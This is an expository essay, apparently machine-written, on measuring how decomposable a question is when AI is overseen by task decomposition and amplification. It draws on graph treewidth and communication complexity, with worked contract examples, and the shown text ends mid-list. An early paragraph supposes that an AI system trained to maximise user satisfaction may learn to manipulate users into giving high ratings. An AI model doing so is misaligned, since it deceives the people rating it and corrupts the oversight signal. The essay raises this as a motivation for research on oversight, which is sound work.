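# Measuring how decomposable a question is before overseeing AI by task decomposition

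## Decomposition as a way to oversee AI, and what a measure would have to predict

Task decomposition is a proposed way of overseeing AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for one person to check. An overseer splits a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a person or a weaker AI model, and combines the results into an answer. This works well for some questions and badly for others. A long sum can be split into shorter sums without losing anything, but the question of whether a novel's ending is justified by the rest of the book probably cannot be split by chapter. An overseer relying on this method would want to know in advance which kind of question they have. Graph theory, information theory and communication complexity (the study of how much separated parties must tell each other to compute something) offer candidate measures, which describe in different ways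 how much the parts of a problem depend on one another.

### The oversight problem and amplification

Developers train an AI system by rewarding good outputs, so someone or something has to recognise a good output. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can check the label on a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which no single person can perform or judge. Judging these tasks by their outcomes takes years. Developers could instead reward something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, but the system may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

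The problem has grown as AI systems have become more capable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a paper on the rival method of having two AIs argue before a human judge, starts from the observation that as tasks get broader, it becomes harder to supply automatic checks that cover every relevant aspect of them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need so much time to verify one that even a single training label would be prohibitively expensive.

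Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification, which breaks a question into parts and uses many calls to a weaker answerer to answer or judge what one call cannot.

1. A question arrives, often with a large context. The context might be a hundred-page design document, and the question what its largest risks are.
2. A human expert, who can look at small parts of the document but need not read it all, writes a subquestion. A copy of the current AI model answers it. The expert reads that answer and writes the next subquestion, up to a fixed number.
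3. The expert combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to give that same answer directly, without the intermediate steps, and go back to step 1 with the improved model.

At the start the model answers at random, so the expert can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to answer these, the expert can then use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the range of questions gradually widens. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Training repeatedly makes M imitate Amp(M). Developers could also have the expert and the helpers together score another model's output and use the score as that model's reward. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to take this second form, though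 they did not test it.

An answerer is the person or model that handles one subquestion and sees only the context it receives. The aggregator is whoever combines the answers. In the scheme above, the human expert is the aggregator and also decides how to split the question.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) sets out two assumptions behind this approach. A person who cannot do a whole task can still identify clear, smaller components of it, and can do very small instances of it, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. In the paper's example, a human splits the defence of a network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those two attacks might interact. Nobody can answer the last subquestion from one half of the network, and someone working from the first two answers needs them to mention whichever details turn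 out to matter.

The 2018 experiments tested the training cycle on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a graph and repeatedly applying a permutation (a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items). The permutation problem splits exactly, because applying the permutation 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times more. Amplification learned all five problems almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It used the splitting procedure between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples.

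But a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues state clearly that the results don't show whether people can decompose real tasks. The model that answered the subquestions also had the entire context in encoded form, and only the splitter worked from fragments. The experiments therefore divided the question but not the information, and dividing both is a harder test. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

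### HCH and factored cognition

Alignment researchers use HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", as an idealised model of what amplification would compute with unlimited resources and perfect training. In HCH, a person can put questions to a machine that answers each one exactly as that person would if they, too, could consult the machine. In effect, the person consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, and so on, forming a tree.

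Nobody can build HCH, but it lets us separate whether the tree gives good answers from whether a trained model imitates the tree faithfully. Decomposability bears on the first. If the tree fails to answer a question because splitting it up loses something essential, a model that imitates the tree perfectly will fail too.

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can break hard thinking into what Ought's *Factored Cognition* calls "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought, a research organisation, later tested the idea on human participants. The approach is attractive for oversight because it makes reasoning explicit, so a supervisor can inspect each step as well as the final result.

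It is hard to say how much dependence "mostly" allows. In principle, a tree of people can execute any algorithm if they can pass each other references to long documents, because each person only has to carry out one simple instruction. So the hypothesis is mainly about whether people who each see a small part of the problem for a few minutes can come up with the right steps. For example, a reader who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has built up concepts by working through easier exercises, and it isn't clear how a series of people working fifteen minutes each would write that understanding down for one another.

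### Three questions about 20 contracts

Suppose a firm has signed 20 contracts and wants to know three things.

- (a) Which contract has the highest penalty?
- (b) Do any two contracts contradict each other?
- (c) Can the firm honour all 20 together?

Question (a) splits easily as long as no penalty clause depends on another contract. Twenty answerers read one contract each and report one amount, and the aggregator picks the largest. But if contract 7 sets its penalty at twice the penalty in contract 3, the reader of contract 7 can't report an amount until the reader of contract 3 supplies one.

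For question (b), suppose each answerer again sees one contract. No answerer can observe a contradiction, because a contradiction involves two contracts. For example, contract 4 may give a distributor exclusive rights in Norway while contract 15 lets another company sell in Bergen. The answerers therefore have to exchange information, but the reader of contract 4 cannot tell which clauses will conflict with another contract. In the worst case, that reader must send nearly the entire contract to avoid leaving out a clause that matters.

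Suppose the question and the contracts stay the same, but each answerer sees two contracts instead of one. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and each can be checked independently. One answerer checks each pair and returns a yes or a no, and the aggregator reports a contradiction if any answerer said yes.

Larger windows reduce the number of checks further. If the firm sorts the contracts into four groups of five and gives each answerer two groups, six answerers cover every pair, but each must read ten contracts and consider 45 possible conflicts. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026), a paper on checking database queries, treats this as a general trade-off between the difficulty of each check and the number of checks, and finds that the best split depends on who does the checking.

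Even when each check is easy, a false alarm becomes more likely as the number of checks grows. Suppose each of the 190 answerers wrongly reports a contradiction 1% of the time, independently of the others. A firm whose contracts are all compatible would then get at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99^190, or about 85%. Reducing that to 5% would require each answerer to raise a false alarm only about once in 3,700 checks.

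Question (c) resembles (b), but finding no conflict in any of the 190 pairs does not settle it. Suppose each contract obliges the firm to deliver 10 tonnes of steel in June, and the firm can make only 195 tonnes. It can honour any 19 contracts, which need 190 tonnes, but not all 20, which need 200. An answerer who has read all but one of the contracts therefore finds nothing wrong.

This case is easy once someone notices that June output is the constraint, because each answerer can then report a tonnage and the aggregator can add up the 20 numbers. Real contracts also involve dates, staff, exclusivity and payment conditions that depend on one another. The only schedule that satisfies some contracts may break others, and then there may be no short list of figures to collect. Depending on how the obligations interact, (c) can be nearly as easy as (a), or it can require someone to consider all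 the contracts at once.

### Decomposition loss

Decomposition loss is the fall in answer quality when a system answers a question through subquestions, compared with one answerer who has the whole context. With accuracy as the measure of quality,

loss = accuracy of one answerer with the whole context − accuracy of the split system.

If one reader with all 20 contracts answers (b) correctly for 90 firms in 100, and a team of single-contract readers does so for 70, the loss is 20 percentage points. The loss is negative if the team does better than the single reader. Amplification depends on a negative loss, because its key assumption is that a human coordinating several copies of a model can outperform one copy. According to Christiano and colleagues, even ten copies that together do only 10% better than one provide a useful training signal. The copies may work one after another, which helps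 with tasks that people find hard to do in parallel.

Nobody can read the loss off the question alone. It depends on four choices that the overseer makes.

**How to divide the context.** Question (b) becomes a different kind of question when each answerer sees two contracts instead of one. What each answerer is asked about their piece matters just as much. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split questions into about nine subtasks on average, passed the ones it was unsure of to people, and combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, by 18 on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and by 10 on a test of factual search. Accuracy did not improve on three sets of deception-detection questions. The model had split those conversations by topic,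 for instance into subtasks about gardening advice, so nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

These figures come from a subset of 191 questions spread over eight datasets, so each is based on a small sample. The largest gain was on QuALITY, where only 0.5% of subtasks went to a person, so it provides almost no evidence about people working from fragments.

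**How long messages may be.** A few digits are enough for (a), while (b) with one contract per answerer may need nearly the full text. Short messages are easier to inspect and to imitate in training, but they leave out whatever the sender did not think to include.

Whether decomposition helps depends partly on how able the answerers are. Xu and colleagues found that the same delegation method lowered scores by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their participants were lay people recruited online, and they note that experts might have done quite differently. One plausible explanation is that a piece of a hard physics problem can be as far beyond a layperson as the whole problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that, in general, decomposition helps as long as people can judge each subtask correctly more easily than the main task.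 The paper leaves open how far this holds for AI alignment research. Small errors also add up. In the 2018 permutation experiments, accuracy dropped slightly with each further level of splitting, because one right answer required several right answers at the level below.

Overseeing AI by decomposition depends on how well the aggregator combines the subanswers. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) examined systems that turn plain-language questions into database queries. A model split 82 questions into 258 subquestions, and human annotators judged 250 of them valid, meaning relevant and logically correct as a step. Invalid subquestions are therefore unlikely to be the main source of error. The other possible sources are valid subquestions that are incomplete or in the wrong order, and mistakes in combining the results. The annotators did not measure how much each of these contributes, so the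 evidence that the aggregator is at fault comes partly from ruling out invalid subquestions. In other tasks, combining is hard for a different reason. A human who compares two designs for a transit system has to weigh cost against usefulness and risk, and no subanswer settles how to do that.

Whether decomposition helps or hurts can depend on how quality is measured. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) revised the delegation method so that the model states the overall objective and explains why each subtask matters to it. Groups of human raters were 62.5% accurate unaided and 64.5% accurate with the method. On the questions that the comparison AI model got wrong, however, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. This fall matters more than the overall gain because an overseer's job is to catch the AI's errors. Some of the fall may have little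 to do with splitting the task. The model had already filled in many of the subtasks (96% of them on one dataset), so raters were often reviewing its answers, and the researchers could not establish that they had assigned participants to conditions at random.

### What a measure has to do

A useful measure of decomposability must be computable before anyone delegates the question, predict the decomposition loss, and work for questions that no one can answer alone. No established measure does all of this. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues wrote that it "remains open" which tasks can be usefully decomposed and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when a task is split.

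The first requirement is partly a limit on how much work a measure can take. Listing which of the 20 contracts share a party, a product or a delivery date takes little work and gives some idea of where conflicts could arise. A full account of how all the obligations interact would be much more informative, but producing it would more or less answer question (c). A measure therefore has to rely on something closer to the list.

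To predict the loss, a measure needs the overseer's choices as inputs. A single score for question (b) would be the same whether each answerer gets one contract or two, so it would be wrong in at least one of those cases. The prediction also has to be specific enough to act on. Anyone can say after a failure that the parts must have interacted, but an overseer needs to know beforehand whether decomposing this question, with these answerers and messages of this length, will probably lose 5 points or 40.

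The last requirement is the hardest to test. If no one can answer a question alone, there is no single-answerer accuracy to put into the formula for the loss, and usually no answer key either. Researchers can check a measure only on questions small enough for someone to know the answer, and must then extrapolate to larger ones. A mathematical argument extrapolates well in one respect, because the count of pairs is as valid for 20,000 contracts (199,990,000 pairs) as it is for 20. However, it assumes that answerers never misread a clause. A formula fitted to the scores of real people and models includes their mistakes, but it may fail on tasks larger than those it was fitted to.

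## Dependency graphs: depth, separators and treewidth

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. For example, a list of which contracts share a party, a product or a delivery date is a graph whose nodes are contracts. In a dependency graph, the nodes are subquestions or variables, and an edge means that one of them feeds or constrains the other. An overseer can often draw such a graph before anyone answers anything, which is when a measure of decomposability has to be available.

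### Depth and width

When one subquestion needs the answer to another, the edge becomes an arrow. In question (a), where the firm wants the highest penalty, 20 arrows run from the contracts to the aggregator. If a cross-reference makes contract 7's penalty depend on contract 3's, another arrow runs from contract 3 to contract 7. Depth is the number of arrows on the longest path, which is how many handovers must happen one after another, however many answerers the firm employs. The cross-reference raises it from 1 to 2. Width is roughly the number of subquestions answerers can work on at the same time, which is 20 without the cross-reference and 19 with it.

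In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues used graphs like this to predict the errors of a single model. They took tasks with a known algorithm, such as long multiplication and logic-grid puzzles, and made every intermediate value a node. Dividing the number of nodes by the depth gives a measure of width they call average parallelism. As average parallelism rose, the accuracy of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. Training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications made it almost perfect on the problem sizes in the training data, but it still failed on wider and deeper problems.

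Their explanation is that errors propagate. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong value becomes right again by luck with probability at most c. The chance sₙ of having the right value after n steps then satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, the chance is at most 39% after 100 steps, and with more steps the bound falls towards c/(c + ε), about 9%. The same arithmetic applies to a chain of answerers unless somebody checks the intermediate results.

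Later models have moved the point at which this happens. In *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 92% of the logic-grid puzzles with its extended reasoning switched off. Models have improved less at multiplication. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), accuracy still drops sharply as the number of digits grows, often to nearly zero. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested models on finding paths through graphs. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, handled harder graphs than ordinary models did, but even on a simple chain their accuracy fell at large depths. So depth still matters, but a limit measured on one model may not apply to newer ones.

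Width also affects decomposition loss through context length. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) mathematically models an agent that makes more errors as its context fills up. If the agent works through W separate branches of L steps each in one context, its loss grows with (WL)². With a fresh context for each branch, the loss grows with W × L². For four branches, the loss with a single context is therefore about four times as large, before counting any loss from handing over results. But one agent that clears its context between branches reduces the loss by just as much, so a wide graph is a reason to split the context, but not necessarily to use several answerers.

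A problem can be hard for reasons that depth and width don't capture. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), most of the best models solved proof problems whose steps form a simple directed graph. But none reached 40% on a family of problems about how many elements subsets may contain, even though some easier families had larger problems. The hard families have interlocking constraints, as in question (c).

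### Shared variables and separators

Question (c) is whether the firm can honour all 20 contracts together. No contract has to be considered before another, so the directed graph is as shallow as the one for question (a). But decisions made under one contract have to fit those made under others.

If each contract leaves the firm one choice, such as delivering in June or July, we can represent each choice as a node and draw an undirected edge between two choices whenever some term restricts them jointly. We then say the two contracts "share a term".

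A separator is a set of nodes whose removal breaks the graph into unconnected pieces. If each contract shares a term only with the next, the choice in contract 10 separates contracts 1–9 from contracts 11–20. Once someone fixes that choice, two answerers can work on the two sides independently. Nobody knows in advance which option to choose, so the answerer with contracts 1–9 works out both cases and reports, for example, "possible if contract 10 delivers in June, impossible if July". This report is a table with two entries, however long the nine contracts are. If the separator contains s such choices, the table has up to 2^s entries, one for each combination.

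### Tree decompositions

A tree decomposition makes cuts like this throughout the graph. It sorts the nodes into overlapping groups, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree, which is a graph without loops. The arrangement has to meet two conditions:

- Every node is in some bag, and the two ends of every edge appear together in at least one bag.
- The bags that contain any given node form a connected part of the tree.

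The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth w of a graph is the smallest width among its decompositions. Subtracting one gives trees a treewidth of 1.

These conditions let local work produce a correct whole. If each bag goes to one answerer, at least one answerer can check each term, because all the choices a term restricts appear together in some bag. (A term that restricts three or more choices joins every pair of them, and nodes that are all joined to each other always appear together in some bag.) The bags containing a given choice are connected, so if neighbours agree about that choice, everyone who has it agrees. If every answerer satisfies their own terms and neighbours agree on the choices they share, the combined plan breaks no term.

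The answerers can find such a plan as follows.

1. An answerer at the edge of the tree considers every combination of the choices in their bag. For each setting of the choices shared with the next bag, they report whether any combination works.
2. The next answerer discards the combinations that these reports rule out, and reports inwards in the same way.
3. If any combination survives in the last bag, the firm can honour all the contracts. That answerer picks one and passes it back out, and the others fill in the rest.

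The reports have to be tables because a single local solution can be the wrong one. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice must meet Bob and Charlie separately. Bob is free only in the afternoon, while Alice and Charlie are free in both the morning and the afternoon. An answerer who sees only Alice's and Charlie's calendars could reasonably book the afternoon, which would leave no time for Bob. If the answerer reports that both times work, the aggregator can schedule Charlie for the morning.

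Two neighbouring bags share at most w nodes, a standard result that *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) also relies on. (If they shared more, one bag would contain the other and the two could merge.) With yes-or-no choices, an answerer may therefore have to pass a neighbour a table of up to 2^w entries. For the 20 contracts, the result depends on which of them share terms:

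| Which contracts share a term | Edges | Treewidth | Largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each with the next | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| All with one master agreement | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Each with the next, and the last with the first | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Each with its neighbours in a 4-by-5 grid | 31 | 4 | 16 |
| Every pair | 190 | 19 | 524,288 |

In the first case, a chain of 20 contracts, 19 bags of two contracts each are enough, and the bags would be no larger for a chain of 20,000. Joining the ends into a ring adds one edge and doubles the size of the table, because contract 1 now has to be in every bag. When every pair shares a term, all 20 contracts have to go in one bag, so there is no real split. An answerer handling contract 1 separately might have to report on each of the 2^19 = 524,288 combinations of the other 19 choices.

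Treewidth also bears on the overseer's decision about how much each answerer sees, because this procedure needs answerers who can handle w + 1 contracts at once. Finding the exact treewidth of a large graph can take too long to be practical, but fast approximate methods usually give a usable decomposition.

### ACONIC

Zhou and colleagues turned this procedure into a method called ACONIC (Analysis of Constraint-Induced Complexity). It rewrites a task as a constraint problem, with variables, the values each can take, and rules about which values can go together. Standard software then computes a tree decomposition, and a language model works on one bag at a time.

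The main test of ACONIC used SAT-Bench, which consists of story puzzles generated from logical formulas. A model assigned values to the variables over several rounds. In the baseline, it saw every condition in every round. With ACONIC, the software found a condition that the current values violated and showed the model only the conditions in the same bag. Completion rose from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which attempted a random half of the puzzles, and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B, which attempted all of them.

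Zhou and colleagues also plotted each puzzle by its treewidth and its number of bags. The plots show what they call "frontiers of difficulty", which separate mostly solved puzzles from mostly failed ones. Without ACONIC, the models could solve puzzles with higher treewidth only if those puzzles had fewer bags. Claude's frontier was further out than Llama's, and ACONIC moved both outwards. This is the most direct evidence that treewidth is related to what language models can solve. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure how well the frontier would predict success on new puzzles, and the number of bags partly reflects puzzle size.

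It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the graph. Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model proposes and compares several lines of reasoning without a dependency graph, completed 34.8% of the puzzles with Llama, only 1.7 percentage points less than ACONIC. The graph's main advantage may be that the model uses fewer tokens (words or parts of words). On a smaller sample spread evenly over treewidths and numbers of bags, ACONIC solved 29.3% of the puzzles and Tree of Thoughts 26.8%, probably a difference of one or two puzzles. But ACONIC used about 19,000 tokens per puzzle, while Tree of Thoughts used about 210,000.

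ACONIC also used a single model that kept the story and all the current values throughout, so no information had to fit into a table. The experiment shows that a tree decomposition can help direct a model's attention, but it is much weaker evidence about answerers who each see only a fragment.

The second test used Spider, a benchmark in which models turn plain-language questions into database queries. The nodes are the database's tables, and the edges are the links between tables declared in the database. The model wrote part of the query for each bag, and a final step merged the parts. Accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 50.7% for Tree of Thoughts with the whole database layout, and the gain ranged from 3.6 to 7.5 points across difficulty levels. ACONIC also discarded irrelevant tables at the start, so some of this gain may come from the shorter input.

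In both tests, the graph was available in advance, because the SAT-Bench puzzles come with their underlying formulas and a database records the links between its tables. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software can handle these tasks, since a constraint solver can solve the puzzles and a simple path search can find the links between tables. They add that many practical tasks are too ambiguous, or too dependent on vague context, to write down completely as constraints. An overseer with a pile of contracts has no ready-made graph or solver.

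The single-agent baseline has risen too. Hong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ACONIC, gave four 2026 models 200 SAT-Bench puzzles without decomposing them, and the models answered between 80% and 98% correctly. The models only had to give a final answer, which is easier than assigning every variable. Still, a method that helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have little room to improve newer models' accuracy on these puzzles.

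### Does treewidth predict errors?

Developers of search agents already use treewidth to grade questions by difficulty. *REDSearcher* (2026) estimates the search effort a question requires as N × d^(k+1), where N is the number of steps, d the number of candidates at each step and k the treewidth. A question about someone's father's father forms a chain, which has treewidth 1. The question "In which 1990 gangster film did the director cast his own daughter as the ..." has treewidth 2, because the film, the director and the actress must all be consistent with one another. With ten candidates per step, each extra unit of treewidth multiplies the estimate by ten.

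REDSearcher calls this formula a coarse proxy and uses it to design training questions. The paper also notes that a question of high treewidth can be easy if a single web page contains all the facts. It says that most existing multi-step question sets have treewidth 1. If so, good results from decomposition on those sets are little evidence of how well decomposition works on questions like (c).

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested the link between graph structure and errors more directly. It compared logical formulas of nearly equal size and density, built either on ladder-shaped graphs, which have treewidth 2, or on expander graphs, which are so well connected that they have no small separators. A standard solver reached up to 51 times as many dead ends on the expander formulas, but the gap was much smaller at the sizes given to the language models.

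If treewidth predicted errors, the models should have done better on the ladders. Llama 3.3 did 20 percentage points better and Mistral Large 3 did 17 points better, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. Across all three, the difference was 1.7 points, indistinguishable from zero. Superficial features sometimes mattered far more. On another family of formulas, renaming the variables and shuffling the order cut Llama 3.3's accuracy from 100% to under 7%, although neither change affects the logic.

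This counts against treewidth as a predictor of one model's mistakes, at least on small formulas. The formulas had at most 30 variables, so the expanders' treewidth was probably only a few units higher than the ladders'. Verma also gave each model the whole formula, so the experiment did not measure decomposition loss. Treewidth could still be a good guide to how much answerers must tell each other when each sees only a fragment, even if it is a poor guide to how well one model does alone.

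Other features of the graph somewhat predict a single model's errors. Hong and colleagues computed 41 of them, including density and the number of independent loops but not treewidth, from graphs built with a language model's help. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. The 41 features scored 0.70, and a neural network applied to the graph itself scored 0.73. The best existing method, which ignores the graph, scored 0.69.

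Two of their puzzles show how a summary of a graph can miss a large difference in difficulty. Both describe the same seven golfers with the same six clues, but one asks who finished last and the other who finished second-to-last. Forty of the 41 features are identical. Qwen3.5-9B got the first right in all ten attempts and the second in none, because one of the clues states who finished last. Treewidth would probably miss this difference too, since it depends on how the clues connect and hardly at all on which finisher the question asks for.

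### What a graph leaves out

An edge records that two choices depend on each other, but not how much information the dependence involves. In a variant of the steel example, the firm can deliver each of the 20 contracts' 10 tonnes in June or July, and June output is the only shared limit. That limit joins every pair of choices, so the treewidth is 19. But someone who has gone through 19 contracts only needs to pass on the June total so far, which has 20 possible values (0, 10, 20 and so on up to 190), far fewer than the 524,288 possible combinations of those 19 choices.

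If the overseer added the running totals to the graph as extra variables, the treewidth would fall from 19 to 2. Treewidth therefore depends on how someone writes the problem down, and a high value may only mean that nobody has found the right summary yet. 2^w is also a worst case for other reasons. If every term restricts only two yes-or-no choices, a standard algorithm quickly settles question (c) even when all 190 pairs share a term. Question (b), about contradictions, still splits into pairwise checks on the same dense graph because the firm has no choices to coordinate.

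Dependence can also be weak, which an ordinary graph cannot show. The strength of dependence is central to the idea of a nearly decomposable system, which the economist Herbert Simon described in 1962. For example, a well-insulated building might have thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days to match each other. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. An unweighted graph uses the same kind of edge for a thick wall as for a thin partition, so it loses the structure that makes the building easy to describe.

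Database theorists have developed versions of treewidth that weigh a bag by the information in it instead of counting its variables. Entropic width, for example, measures this information by its entropy, in bits. A bag that contains a unit price, a quantity and a total price has three variables, but the total adds no information because it can be calculated from the other two. *Separating Notions of Graph Width* (Lanzinger, Merkl and Suciu, 2026) constructs a graph with 32 nodes on which five such widths all differ, though only slightly, ranging from 6 to about 6.33.

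These widths still depend only on the graph. Each takes the worst case over many ways of spreading information across the nodes, with a cap on how much any one edge can hold. Two firms whose contracts form the same graph get the same widths, even if one firm's answerers would need only a running total and the other's would need the full table.

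## Communication complexity: how much the answerers must tell each other

In the steel example, an answerer only has to pass on the June total so far. The total has 20 possible values, so this takes five bits, which can distinguish 2^5 = 32 values. Communication complexity measures this exchange directly, as the least number of bits that parties holding different parts of an input must exchange to compute an answer, regardless of the dependency graph's shape.

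### Yao's model

Yao (1979), in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*, considered two people who each know a whole number that the other does not. They take turns sending one bit at a time to work out a yes-or-no fact about the two numbers. Yao's example is whether the sum of the numbers is odd. One person sends a single bit to tell the other whether their own number is odd, and the other then knows the answer. One bit is enough even if the numbers have a thousand digits.

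A protocol is the procedure the two people agree on beforehand. It is measured by the number of bits they exchange on the worst possible pair of inputs, and the communication complexity is the lowest such number among protocols that always give the right answer. A more lenient version lets the two people toss coins and be wrong with probability up to, say, one third. Neither version counts local computation, so each person can think about their own input for as long as they like, and the measure reflects only the difficulty that comes from dividing the information.

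In amplification, a subquestion is a query and its answer is a message. The number of rounds, meaning messages that must follow one another, corresponds to the depth of the tree. Amplification usually involves more than two parties, but two-party results still apply. If the parties are split into two groups, with some of the answerers in one and everyone else, including the aggregator, in the other, the messages between the groups must contain at least as many bits as two people would need if each held all of one group's documents. This bound only matters if the overseer divides the context, which didn't happen in the 2018 amplification experiments.

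Question (a), which asks for the highest penalty among 20 contracts, requires little communication in this model. If every penalty is a whole number of euros below 2^20 (about a million), each reader sends 20 bits and the aggregator picks the largest number. The total is 400 bits, however long the contracts are. By comparison, a single ten-page contract might have 30,000 characters, or 240,000 bits at eight bits per character.

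### INDEX: who speaks first

In the INDEX problem in computer science, one party holds a table of K yes-or-no entries and the other wants to know one entry. Suppose a reader has a contract with 1,024 clauses, some cancelled by later amendments, and the aggregator needs to know whether a particular clause is still in force.

If the reader has to speak first and can send only one message, they must send all K bits. There are 2^K possible tables, but fewer than K bits allow fewer than 2^K different messages, so at least two tables lead to the same message. Those tables differ in some entry, and if the aggregator needs that entry, it will be wrong about one of them.

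Tolerating some errors doesn't make the required message much shorter. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) proves that if a table has at least about 300 entries with random contents, and the message is only a tenth as long as the table, the recipient gets a randomly chosen entry wrong at least one time in eight.

If the aggregator speaks first, it can name one of the 1,024 clauses in log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits and get a one-bit reply, so the exchange takes 11 bits instead of 1,024.

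This is roughly the difference between asking someone to summarise a contract and asking them a specific question about it. The expert in amplification writes subquestions one at a time, so they can ask for exactly what is missing. A system that gives every reader the same general instruction and then merges their reports can't do this. But asking specific questions only reduces communication if the expert knows which clause to ask about.

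### Set disjointness: looking for an overlap

For question (b), whether any two contracts contradict each other, the aggregator usually doesn't know what to ask. Suppose contract 4 lists the products that one distributor alone may sell in Norway, and contract 15 lists the products that another company may sell there. The contracts conflict if any product is on both lists. This is the set disjointness problem, in which two parties each hold a subset of n items and must decide whether the subsets share an item.

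If the parties must always answer correctly, they need to exchange at least n bits, however many rounds they take. The proof is short enough to work through with n = 3.

1. Three products have eight possible subsets. Pair each subset S with its complement, the products that S leaves out. The two lists in each of these eight pairs don't overlap.
2. Suppose two of the pairs, S with its complement and T with its complement, led to exactly the same conversation. What each person sends depends only on their own list and the conversation so far. So a person holding S and a person holding the complement of T would also have this conversation, and would conclude that their lists don't overlap. The same is true of T and the complement of S.
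3. But S and T are different, so one of them contains a product that the other lacks. At least one of the two swapped pairs therefore does overlap, and the protocol gets it wrong.
4. A protocol that is never wrong thus needs eight different conversations for the eight pairs, which takes at least three bits. With n products there are 2^n pairs, so it takes at least n bits.

As Roughgarden recounts, Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that the parties must still exchange at least some fixed fraction of n bits, even if they can toss coins and occasionally err. Asking questions first cut INDEX from 1,024 bits to 11, but here it saves at most a constant factor.

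The parties can communicate much less if both lists are short. According to *The non-adaptive query complexity of testing k-parities* (2012), two parties with k items each need on the order of k bits if both can send messages. If only one can, they need on the order of k log k, provided k is small compared with √n. A firm that sells 10,000 products but names only a dozen in each contract can therefore have every reader send the dozen names. Contradictions between clauses in ordinary prose are harder to detect this way, because the reader may not be able to list everything that a clause rules out.

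If a separate reader checks each of the 190 pairs and sends one bit, the total is 190 bits, but the readers do 380 contract readings instead of 20. Communication complexity doesn't count the extra reading, although an overseer needs the resources to do it.

### Pointer chasing: the number of rounds

Some questions need a chain of lookups in which each answer determines the next query. For example, suppose two archives each hold about a million documents (2^20), and every document cites exactly one document in the other archive. Which document do we reach after following k citations from a given document?

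Two archivists can take turns naming the next document. Each name takes 20 bits, so a chain of four citations takes four messages and 80 bits. Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* that this method is close to the best possible. For a chain of k citations and n documents in each archive, the archivists need on the order of k log(n/k) bits, however many messages they exchange.

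Taking away one round can greatly increase the number of bits the parties must exchange. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) proves that with k − 1 rounds they need on the order of n/k + k bits. For four citations and a million documents, n/k is about 262,000, compared with 80 bits for the full four rounds. The bound leaves out a constant factor, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. The archivists face a similar jump if they have all k rounds but the wrong one starts. The difference shrinks for long chains. Fischer and colleagues show that once k exceeds roughly √n, about 1,000 citations here, following the chain takes nearly as many bits as working around the missing round.

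If an overseer caps the depth of an amplification tree below the length of the chain, the answerers must therefore send large parts of their tables instead of single entries. Contracts contain chains like this when one clause defines a term by referring to another agreement, which refers to a third. The length of the chain may be unknown until someone has followed it.

### Three regimes for transformer agents

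Yao's two people have unlimited time to think, which language models don't. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, worked out what happens when the parties are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They divide an input of N tokens equally among w agents, who are the answerers, and one agent acts as manager, or aggregator. At each time step an agent either adds a token to its own written reasoning or receives a token from another agent. The paper measures three quantities:

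- Size is the total number of steps that all the agents take, which stands for the total computation.
- Depth is again the length of the longest path, here counted in steps, and stands for the elapsed time.
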